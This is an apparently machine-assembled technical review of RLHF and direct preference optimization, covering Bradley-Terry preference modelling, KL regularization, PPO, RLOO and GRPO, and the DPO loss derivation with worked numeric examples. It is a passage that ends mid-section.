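# Reinforcement learning and direct preference objectives for aligning language models: theory and evidence

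## Language models, preference data and the two training routes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO) are two ways of training a language model on human judgments about which of two answers is better. RLHF fits a separate scoring model, called the reward model, to those judgments and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. DPO trains the language model directly on the judgments with a classification-style loss, without a reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO from the objective that RLHF maximizes, and the two methods have the same solution under certain premises. Much of the research since 2023 examines whether those premises hold for real models and data.

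### A language model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words: "learning" may be one token, or two, "learn" and "-ing". Given a prompt x and the tokens produced so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The product of these probabilities is the probability of a whole response y made of tokens y_1 to y_m:

π(y|x) = π(y_1|x) × π(y_2|x, y_1) × … × π(y_m|x, y_1, …, y_(m−1))

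A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability. Here the action is the entire response, and the policy is the distribution π(y|x). Whole responses have tiny probabilities (a hundred tokens at 0.5 each give about 10^−30), so the formulas in this field take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and compare the probability of one response under two models.

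Developers fit a policy to text by maximum likelihood. Among all settings of the model's parameters θ, they look for the one under which the observed data are most probable, which amounts to minimizing the average negative log probability:

L(θ) = −E[log π_θ(y|x)]

where E stands for the average over the data. Pretraining applies this loss to a huge corpus, more than 15 trillion tokens in the case of Meta's Llama 3, according to Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial on the mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies it again to a far smaller set of demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model then usually serves as the reference policy, π_ref, which training is meant to stay close to. Sometimes the model that wrote a public set of preference data is not available. Rafailov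 and colleagues then make a substitute reference policy by maximum likelihood on the preferred responses.

Training on demonstrations has two limitations. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that maximum likelihood does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the wrong synonym. People also often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer.

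### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w for "win", l for "lose"). In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a user asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response suggests a polite acknowledgement with a reason and a new deadline. The rejected response suggests saying that you were busy and that professors have to deal with it.

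Real pairs are often much closer in quality. Stiennon and colleagues give an example based on a Reddit post. The poster has found only one flea treatment that works, a drug called Comfortis, and worries about its safety. In one summary, Comfortis is among the products that fleas now resist; in the other, nothing has worked. Both are wrong, but a labeler still has to pick one. Disagreement is likely with pairs like this, and labelers in that project agreed with one another on 72% of the training comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports only about 63% agreement between researchers at the AI company Anthropic and the crowdworkers they had hired.

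A model of such data has to predict probabilities of choices. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every response has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the gap between their rewards. If two responses to the same prompt have rewards r_1 and r_2, then:

P(first preferred to second) = e^(r_1) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2)) = σ(r_1 − r_2)

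Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. With a reward gap of 1, the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.368) = 0.73, so people prefer the better response 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Bai and colleagues convert a gap of 1 into about 174 points on the Elo scale used in chess. Zeng and colleagues set out one way to derive the formula, which assumes that a person perceives each reward with some random error and picks whichever response seems better at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the result is the logistic function.

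The formula depends only on the gap between the two responses' rewards. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt therefore changes no prediction, so preference data cannot determine the absolute level of a reward. The model also rules out cyclic preferences. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than C's, the model predicts that people will prefer A to C 88% of the time, even if their actual choices differ.

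To learn rewards from data, developers apply maximum likelihood once more, this time to the choices:

L(r) = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

A reward model incurs a loss of 0.31 on a pair when it scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores it 1 point below. Bai and colleagues checked how well the probabilities implied by such scores match human choices. Reward models trained on helpfulness comparisons alone followed the logistic curve very closely, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident. This is fair evidence for the curve on data of this kind, but weaker evidence for the model's other assumptions, because pooling all pairs with the same score gap would not reveal cycles in preferences or two groups of labelers with opposite tastes.

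### KL divergence

Training on preferences can pull a policy a long way from the reference policy, and the usual measure of that distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The KL divergence of π from π_ref is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under π and its probability under π_ref. It is zero if the two policies assign the same probability to every response and positive otherwise. There are too many possible responses to sum over, but a training program can estimate the average by sampling from π.

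KL divergence is asymmetric because it weights the log probability ratios by the first distribution. Suppose the reference policy splits its probability evenly between two responses and the trained policy gives them 90% and 10%. Then KL(π ‖ π_ref) is 0.37, while KL(π_ref ‖ π) is 0.51. If the trained policy gives the second response zero probability, KL(π ‖ π_ref) rises to only 0.69, while KL(π_ref ‖ π) becomes infinite.

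RLHF penalizes KL(π ‖ π_ref). This penalty is modest if the policy drops half of what the reference policy would write, but large if it puts much probability on responses that the reference policy almost never produces. Supervised fine-tuning maximizes the likelihood of demonstrations, which is the same as minimizing the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the demonstrators' distribution to the model's. The model must then spread its probability over everything the demonstrators might write, good and bad, which Zeng and colleagues call mode-covering. They use mode-seeking for the reverse behavior, in which a model settles on some of the likely responses and ignores others.

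### The two routes

Two-stage RLHF starts with the reward model, typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Developers fit it to the preference pairs with the loss above. In the second stage, the policy, which also starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model, writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far a single update can move the policy. It maximizes the expected reward minus β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing to a single kind of answer and keeps its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. The procedure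 is computationally demanding because, besides the policy, the reference policy and the reward model, PPO commonly trains a fourth network, the value function, which predicts the final reward from an unfinished response.

The direct route has one stage and two networks, the policy and the reference policy. For each preference pair, DPO computes the ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. The loss falls as the chosen response's ratio rises relative to the rejected response's. The policy generates no responses during training, and there is no separate reward model. The justification for DPO is that the RLHF objective has an exact solution, which can be used to find the reward that a given policy would be optimal for. The term "direct preference objective" covers DPO and other losses that take the same approach.

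RLHF and DPO can start from the same fine-tuned model and the same preference comparisons, but the policy learns from different responses. Standard DPO is offline, meaning it trains on a fixed set of responses. The reinforcement learning stage of RLHF is online because it trains on responses the policy has just sampled, known as on-policy samples.

### Origins

The Bradley-Terry model dates from 1952. Paul Christiano and colleagues brought learning from comparisons to deep reinforcement learning in 2017. People compared short clips of agents in simulated environments, and the agents trained against a reward model fitted to those choices. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to language models in 2019, and Rafailov and colleagues follow that work in describing the RLHF pipeline. The summarization model in the 2019 work learned mostly to copy sentences from the source. The labelers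 liked this but the researchers did not, a mismatch that can arise with any preference data.

Stiennon and colleagues responded by collecting comparisons in large batches and training their labelers closely. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to general instructions in InstructGPT, and Bai and colleagues applied it to dialogue with models of up to 52 billion parameters. DPO followed in 2023, with experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) described PPO and DPO as the two most popular algorithms for learning from preferences.

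### Public preference datasets

Collecting comparisons is expensive, so researchers who compare the two routes mostly reuse public ones. Bai and colleagues released HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless"), and Stiennon and colleagues released TL;DR, a set of comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset about safety. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of human labelers, as does Nectar, a dataset described in *RED* (2024). *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presents a public website where visitors compare models.

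| Dataset | Size | Labels from | Responses from | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | About 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons | Crowdworkers | Anthropic's own models, mostly with 52 billion parameters | Bai and colleagues |
| Reddit TL;DR | 64,832 comparisons | Hired and trained labelers | OpenAI's supervised and RLHF models; some human-written summaries | Stiennon and colleagues |
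| PKU-SafeRLHF | 166,800 preferences on 44,600 prompts | People and an AI system jointly | Alpaca models (Llama models after supervised fine-tuning) | Ji and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback | 63,967 prompts with four responses each; 340,025 pairs | GPT-4 | A pool of 17 models, from Alpaca-7B to GPT-4 | Cui and colleagues |
| Nectar | Seven responses per prompt; 3.8 million pairs | GPT-4 | Various models and older datasets | *RED* |
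| Chatbot Arena | 20,465 and 34,269 usable pairs in the 2023 and 2024 releases | Visitors to the website | The many models on the site | Ivison and colleagues |

Studies that name the same dataset may have trained on different data. PKU-SafeRLHF has had several releases. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) uses one with 83,400 entries, and *Suan* (2026) uses one with about 27,000. The dataset also has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the more helpful response in a pair may be the more harmful one, so each study has to choose which label to use. For the TL;DR data, Cui and colleagues report 92,858 pairs, while the original paper reports 64,832.

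GPT-4's output also needs processing before it yields preference pairs. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scores each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A common version of the dataset, which *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses, takes the response with the highest overall score as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. It has about 61,000 training pairs. Ivison and colleagues also build a version from the average of the four scores, and the chosen response can differ between the two versions. Nectar contains full rankings of seven responses, and each ranking yields 21 pairs.

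On Chatbot Arena, a visitor sees answers from two unnamed models and can vote for either one, for a tie, or for "both are bad" (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The basic Bradley-Terry model does not account for ties, and Ivison and colleagues discard them, along with all conversations of more than one turn. Bai and colleagues dropped comparisons in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest degree of preference. Removing ties and weak preferences makes human preferences look more decided than they were. In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful reply, and the conversation continued from that reply. Later turns therefore start from conversations that have already gone wrong, and Bai and colleagues suspected that this made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless.

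In all six datasets, most or all of the responses come from models other than the one a later researcher wants to train. In RLHF, this affects the reward model, which has to judge the new policy's responses after learning from those of other models. In DPO, it affects the policy directly, because the policy trains only on the recorded responses.

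## The reinforcement learning objective and its exact solution

Two-stage RLHF first fits a reward model to preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. It then freezes the reward model, written r from here on, and looks for the policy π that maximizes the RL objective:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average runs over prompts x and over responses y sampled from π. Since the KL divergence is also an average over responses from π, the two terms merge into the average of a single quantity, which Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, call the KL-shaped reward:

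R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

A response loses reward if the policy makes it more likely than the reference policy does, and gains reward if the policy makes it less likely.

### Deriving the optimal policy

Take one prompt, and suppose that the policy may assign any probabilities to the responses as long as they sum to 1. Written out, the objective is:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

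The reward can move inside the logarithm, because r/β is the logarithm of e^(r/β). Taking out a factor of −β gives:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β))]

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) do not sum to 1 over the responses. Call their sum Z(x), the normalizer, and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β)

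Replacing π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) with Z(x) π*(y|x) in the previous line turns the objective into:

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. So π*, which is a Gibbs distribution, is the only optimal policy, and the objective's maximum value is β log Z(x). Maximizing the RL objective is therefore equivalent to minimizing KL(π ‖ π*), the mode-seeking direction of the KL divergence.

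The formula is older than language models. Zeng and colleagues derive it from a model of choice in which a person maximizes expected reward minus a penalty for departing from a default behavior. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) describes it as logarithmic pooling, a standard way of combining probability distributions by multiplying powers of them. One distribution is the reference policy, and the other comes from the rewards, with weight 1/β.

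Comparing two responses removes Z(x):

π*(y_1|x) / π*(y_2|x) = [π_ref(y_1|x) / π_ref(y_2|x)] × e^((r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2))/β)

Adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt leaves π* unchanged, so it doesn't matter that preference data cannot determine the level of the reward. A response with zero probability under the reference policy also has zero probability under π*, whatever its reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so the same β can constrain the policy tightly with one reward model and loosely with another. Errors in the reward are also exponentiated. At β = 0.1, overrating a response by 0.5 multiplies its weight by e^5, or about 148. DPO uses the same formula, solved for the reward.

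### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and β = 1. The normalizer is:

Z = 0.5e^1 + 0.3e^2 + 0.2e^0 = 1.36 + 2.22 + 0.20 ≈ 3.78

Dividing each term by Z gives optimal probabilities of about 0.36 for A, 0.59 for B and 0.05 for C. The optimal policy has an expected reward of 1.53 and a KL divergence of 0.21 from the reference policy, so it scores 1.33, which equals log Z. The reference policy itself scores 1.10. Always answering B would give the maximum reward of 2 but incur a KL penalty of 1.20, for a score of 0.80.

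| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | about 10^−9 | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 1.80 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 1.53 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 1.20 | 0.01 |
| No training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0 |

As β shrinks, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring response. As β grows, it returns to the reference policy.

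### Why training can only approximate the optimum

For real text, Z(x) sums over every possible response. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, put a typical vocabulary at around 10^4 tokens and a text of several paragraphs at around 10^2 tokens, which gives about 10^400 sequences of that length alone. Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives about 10^511 sequences of 100 tokens.

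Z(x) can be hard to estimate by sampling because it is the average of e^(r/β) over responses from the reference policy, and a few rare responses can dominate that average. Suppose β = 0.1 and one response has reward 2 and reference probability one in a million, while all others have reward 0. The rare response contributes about 485 to Z and the others together contribute about 1. A sample of 1,000 responses would miss the rare response 99.9% of the time and give an estimate of 1 instead of 486. Rafailov and colleagues also say that estimating Z(x) takes a lot of computation.

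Knowing Z(x) would still not be enough to generate text from π*, because a language model produces one token at a time, and each next-token probability of π* requires another sum over all the ways the response could continue. Developers therefore train a network π_θ to approximate π*. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats PPO as one of several approximate optimizers of the RL objective.

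### The policy gradient

The reward model scores finished text, and text is made of discrete tokens, so a training program cannot differentiate the reward with respect to the policy's parameters. It can, however, differentiate the probability of each response. Because ∇π = π ∇log π, the gradient of the objective is an average that sampling can estimate:

∇J(θ) = E[R(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y|x)], with y sampled from π_θ

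The KL-shaped reward R contains π_θ, so differentiating it adds a second term to the gradient, −β E[∇log π_θ(y|x)]. This term is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1, so their changes cancel. For the same reason, subtracting a baseline b from R leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as b does not depend on the sampled response. A good baseline makes the gradient estimate much less noisy. The difference R − b estimates the advantage, which is how much better a response is than the policy's average.

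At the start of training in the A, B, C example, the policy equals the reference policy, so R is the reward and its average is 1.1. The advantages are −0.1 for A, 0.9 for B and −1.1 for C, so A becomes slightly less likely even though its reward is positive. At the optimum, all three responses have the same KL-shaped reward, 1.33, so every advantage is zero and the policy stops changing.

Training can also stall far from the optimum. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the gradient is small whenever the KL-shaped reward varies little across the policy's own responses. This happens, for example, if the policy almost never samples the one response that the reward model rates highly. Gradient noise is another obstacle. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025), policies choosing among 100 options still settled some distance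 from π* when trained with a correct gradient estimate, though the distance shrank when each update used more samples.

### REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline

REINFORCE, published by Ronald Williams in 1992, applies the policy gradient directly. It samples a response and updates the parameters with learning rate η:

θ ← θ + η (R(x, y) − b) ∇log π_θ(y|x)

The leave-one-out version, RLOO, samples k responses to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the other k − 1 as the baseline for each:

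gradient estimate = (1/k) Σ_i [R_i − (1/(k−1)) Σ_(j≠i) R_j] ∇log π_θ(y_i|x)

If four responses have KL-shaped rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 0, their leave-one-out advantages are −0.33, 1, 1 and −1.67. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that leaving each response out of its own baseline makes the baseline independent of that response, which keeps the gradient estimate unbiased.

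RLOO treats the whole response as one action and needs no value function. It gives an unbiased estimate of the RL objective's gradient unless it reuses responses from an earlier version of the policy. The estimate is noisy, but Ahmadian and colleagues argue that the noise is tolerable for language models because a pretrained and fine-tuned policy already concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step.

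### PPO

PPO treats each token as an action. Every token y_t receives its share of the KL penalty, −β log[π_θ(y_t|x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t)], where y_<t is the tokens before y_t. The last token also receives the reward model's score. These rewards add up to R(x, y).

To find out which tokens helped, PPO uses its value function V to predict the reward still to come. The step from one token to the next gives an error δ_t = R_t + V_(t+1) − V_t, where R_t is the reward for token t. The advantage estimate adds up the current and later errors with declining weights:

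A_t = δ_t + λδ_(t+1) + λ²δ_(t+2) + …

With λ = 1, the intermediate value predictions cancel, leaving the actual reward from token t onward minus V_t, which gives an unbiased gradient. With a smaller λ, the estimate relies more on the value function's predictions, so it is less noisy but biased wherever those predictions are wrong.

PPO also takes several gradient steps on each batch of responses. Let ρ_t be the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under π_old, the policy that wrote the batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed maximizing the following:

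E[min(ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t)]

The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is often 0.2. With that value, if a token had probability 0.5 under π_old and has a positive advantage, raising its probability above 0.6 doesn't increase the objective further, so its gradient is zero. If the advantage is negative, the gradient is zero below 0.4. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms keeps the gradient nonzero when the token's probability has moved in the wrong direction. Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy from π_old, while the KL penalty limits its total distance from π_ref.

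The first step on a batch follows the ordinary policy gradient, apart from errors in the estimated advantages. Later steps depart from it because the responses and advantages are out of date and because clipping discards part of the gradient. Schulman and colleagues needed clipping in simulated robotics tasks. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, the average was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. When Ahmadian and colleagues trained language models, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average. Their policies changed slowly enough for PPO to stay close to the ordinary policy gradient.

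### GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps PPO's clipping but drops the value function, which is usually about as large as the policy. For each prompt it samples a group of G responses (64 in the original experiments) and computes every advantage from the group's rewards:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

All tokens of response i share this advantage. With |y_i| for the number of tokens in the response, GRPO maximizes:

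E[(1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t (min(ρ_(i,t) A_i, clip(ρ_(i,t), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_(i,t))]

Here D_(i,t) is an estimate of the KL divergence at token t. GRPO subtracts this estimate as a separate term instead of including it in the reward. For rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 0, the advantages are −0.30, 0.90, 0.90 and −1.51.

GRPO does not maximize the RL objective even with perfect optimization. It divides rewards by their standard deviation for each prompt, which has the same effect on the solution as multiplying β by that standard deviation. A prompt whose responses differ in reward by about 0.1 therefore has a tenth of the effective penalty of a prompt whose responses differ by about 1. Relative to the possible gain in reward, the policy moves furthest on prompts whose responses have the most similar rewards. Vojnovic and Yun show that with groups of two, the advantages are always +1 and −1, so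 the size of the reward difference has no effect. GRPO also divides by length, so each token in a bad 1,000-token answer receives a tenth of the correction it would in a 100-token answer.

Vojnovic and Yun derived the stationary policies of GRPO without clipping and found that they do not have the Gibbs form, both because GRPO divides by the standard deviation and because its KL term does not penalize the intended KL divergence. Removing the division and penalizing the intended divergence recovers the RLHF optimum.

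### Estimating the KL term

Training programs estimate the KL divergence from samples. With δ = π_ref(y|x)/π_θ(y|x), three estimators are common:

- k1 = −log δ
- k2 = ½(log δ)²
- k3 = δ − 1 − log δ

With on-policy samples, k1 and k3 are unbiased estimators of the KL divergence, while k2 is slightly biased. Single values of k1 can be negative. For example, if the policy has halved a response's probability relative to the reference model, k1 is −0.69 and k3 is 0.31. GRPO uses k3 because it is never negative and is usually less noisy than k1.

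A good estimate of the KL divergence can still have the wrong gradient. The parameters affect the divergence through both the value computed for each response and which responses the policy samples. Differentiating an estimator as a loss term captures only the first effect. For k1, the expected gradient is then E[∇log π_θ], which is zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. For k3, Tang and Munos show that the expected gradient is that of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence in the opposite direction. Using k1 as a fixed number inside the reward, as PPO and RLOO do, gives the correct gradient. Differentiating k2 also gives the correct gradient, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence.

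Penalizing KL(π_ref ‖ π) gives a different optimum, β π_ref(y|x) / (λ − r(x, y)), where λ is now the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the A, B, C example with β = 1, the probabilities become 0.33, 0.59 and 0.08, close to the Gibbs form's 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. With β = 0.1 they are about 0.05, 0.94 and 0.01, whereas C's probability is about one in a billion under the Gibbs form.

In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare the strength of the two penalties. The correct gradient multiplies ∇log π_θ by −log δ, where δ = π_ref/π_θ, and the k3 loss multiplies it by 1 − δ. These factors are 4.6 and 0.99 when the policy makes a response 100 times more likely than the reference policy does, and −4.6 and −99 when it makes the response 100 times less likely. The k3 loss therefore hardly restrains a policy that produces a response too often, and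 it can cause very large updates when the policy has nearly stopped producing one.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with RLOO and four versions of the penalty. The table lists the average gradient of each version when the whole response counts as one action. It also includes k2, which they did not test.

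| Estimator and place | Average gradient on on-policy samples | Training in Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | That of KL(π ‖ π_ref), as intended | Stable, highest accuracy |
| k1 as a loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| k2 as a loss | That of KL(π ‖ π_ref), as intended | Not tested |
| k3 as a loss | That of KL(π_ref ‖ π) | Stable, lower accuracy |
| k3 in the reward | That of KL(π ‖ π_ref) minus that of KL(π_ref ‖ π) | Partial or complete collapse |

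At β = 0.05, putting k1 in the reward gave better results than using k3 as a loss. For Qwen, the average relative gain was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β = 0.001 and found almost no difference between the two methods in the reward achieved at a given KL divergence. They suggest that the policy stayed so close to the reference policy that the two divergences were nearly equal. The difference was large when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, because the two models started far apart and training with the k3 loss made little progress. The bias seems to matter mainly for policies that move far. All these experiments used mathematics problems, and the reward in the training runs came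 from checking answers, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models fitted to human preferences.

Two further errors are common. First, many programs compute the KL loss token by token and ignore how an early token changes the divergence at later ones. Tang and Munos show that this effect is part of the true gradient. Second, GRPO samples from π_old but averages k3 as if the samples came from the current policy. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) correct this in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* by multiplying k3 by the ratio π_θ/π_old. Differentiating that ratio also restores the missing part of the gradient at each token, so the correction helps even when π_old and π_θ are the same.

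### Changing β and the reference policy during training

The exact solution assumes a fixed β and a fixed reference policy, but many training runs change both. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first RLHF work on language models set a target for the KL divergence, raising β when the divergence was above the target and lowering it when the divergence was below. In the A, B, C example, a target of 0.2 would lead to a β of about 1.

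Iterative GRPO replaces the reference policy with the current policy at the start of each round. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that if every round reached its optimum with the same rewards, k rounds at β would give the same policy as one round at β/k. In the example, two rounds at β = 1 would give the row for β = 0.5. In that paper's experiments, resets and a lower β gave equivalent reward model scores, but resets gave a significantly higher true reward. The result therefore also depended on the path of training, which the formula for the optimum does not capture.

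Many recent recipes for training on reasoning problems drop the KL term. With β = 0, the objective no longer has a unique solution. If a checker marks answers right or wrong, every policy that always answers correctly is optimal, however it phrases its answers. The reference policy then influences the result only as the starting point of training.

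## How direct preference optimization follows from the same objective

DPO takes the formula for the optimal policy, solves it for the reward, and fits that reward to the preference pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss that RLHF uses for its reward model.

### Deriving the loss

The optimal policy for a reward r is:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

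log π*(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

Solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

This still contains Z(x), which sums over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same for both. It cancels:

P(y_1 preferred to y_2) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)) = σ(β log[π*(y_1|x) / π_ref(y_1|x)] − β log[π*(y_2|x) / π_ref(y_2|x)])

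Everything on the right is a probability that a language model can compute. The last step replaces π* with the policy in training, π_θ, and applies maximum likelihood to the recorded choices:

L_DPO(θ) = −E[log σ(β log[π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])]

This is the reward model's loss with β log(π_θ/π_ref), the implicit reward, in place of the reward model's output. We write the implicit reward as r̂(x, y) from here on. Since π_θ is already the optimal policy for its implicit reward, training needs no separate reinforcement learning stage.

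The three-response example from the previous section, with β = 1, shows the cancellation in numbers:

| Response | Reward | π_ref | π* | log(π*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.50 | 0.36 | −0.33 |
| B | 2 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| C | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.33 |

Each log-ratio is the reward minus log Z, which is 1.33. B's log-ratio is 1 higher than A's and 2 higher than C's, matching the gaps between their rewards. The two policies' probabilities therefore imply the same preferences as the rewards: people prefer B to A 73% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. At the start of training, all log-ratios are zero, so every implied preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69. At π*, the average loss on comparisons of A and B is 0.58, the lowest possible given that people choose A 27% of the time.

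The loss for a preference pair is computed from four log probabilities. Suppose the chosen response has log probability −40 under the policy and −42 under the reference policy, and the rejected response has −45 under the policy and −44 under the reference policy. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1. The implied probability of preferring the chosen response is σ(0.3), or 57%, and the loss is 0.55.

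β determines how far the policy has to move to account for a preference, and the loss has no separate KL term. For a reward gap of 1, the ratio of the two responses' probabilities must change by a factor of e^(1/β). That factor is about 7 at β = 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarization, and about 22,000 at β = 0.1, their default. Spread over two responses of 100 tokens each, the larger factor amounts to a change of about 5% in each token's probability.

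### The gradient

Write u for the difference r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l). The derivative of −log σ(u) is −σ(−u), and the reference policy is frozen, so only log π_θ contributes to the gradient of u. The result is:

∇L_DPO(θ) = −β E[σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) × (∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x))]

A training step moves against this gradient, so the difference in the last bracket pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected response's down. The factor σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) is a weight equal to the probability, under the implicit reward, that the rejected response is preferred. Pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order therefore get the most weight. The weight is 0.5 at the start of training, falls to 0.12 if the implicit reward puts the chosen response 2 points ahead, and rises to 0.88 if it puts the rejected response 2 points ahead.

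The weight also keeps training from diverging. Without it, the loss would be log π_θ(y_l|x) − log π_θ(y_w|x), which has no lower bound because the policy can always make the rejected response less likely. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a model this way, its summary of a Reddit post about dating was "girl" followed by "when" over and over.

If people disagree about which response in a pair is better, the gradients from opposite labels partly cancel. The net gradient is proportional to the difference between the share of people who prefer the first response and the share that the policy implies, so it is zero when the two shares are equal.

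DPO and reinforcement learning can start out in nearly the same direction. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, rewrite the DPO loss for the idealized case in which the comparisons cover all responses. Their result implies that, at the start of training, DPO pushes each response up or down in proportion to its win rate against a random response from the data, minus one half. In the example, if the data come from the reference policy and a response ties with itself, these values are −0.02 for A, 0.19 for B and −0.23 for C. The advantages in the policy gradient were −0.1, 0.9 and −1.1, so the signs and the order match. The match depends on comparisons that cover all three responses.

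### Reward equivalence classes

Dropping β log Z(x) might seem to limit the rewards that DPO can learn. Rafailov and colleagues prove that it does not, as far as preferences and optimal policies are concerned. They call two rewards equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt:

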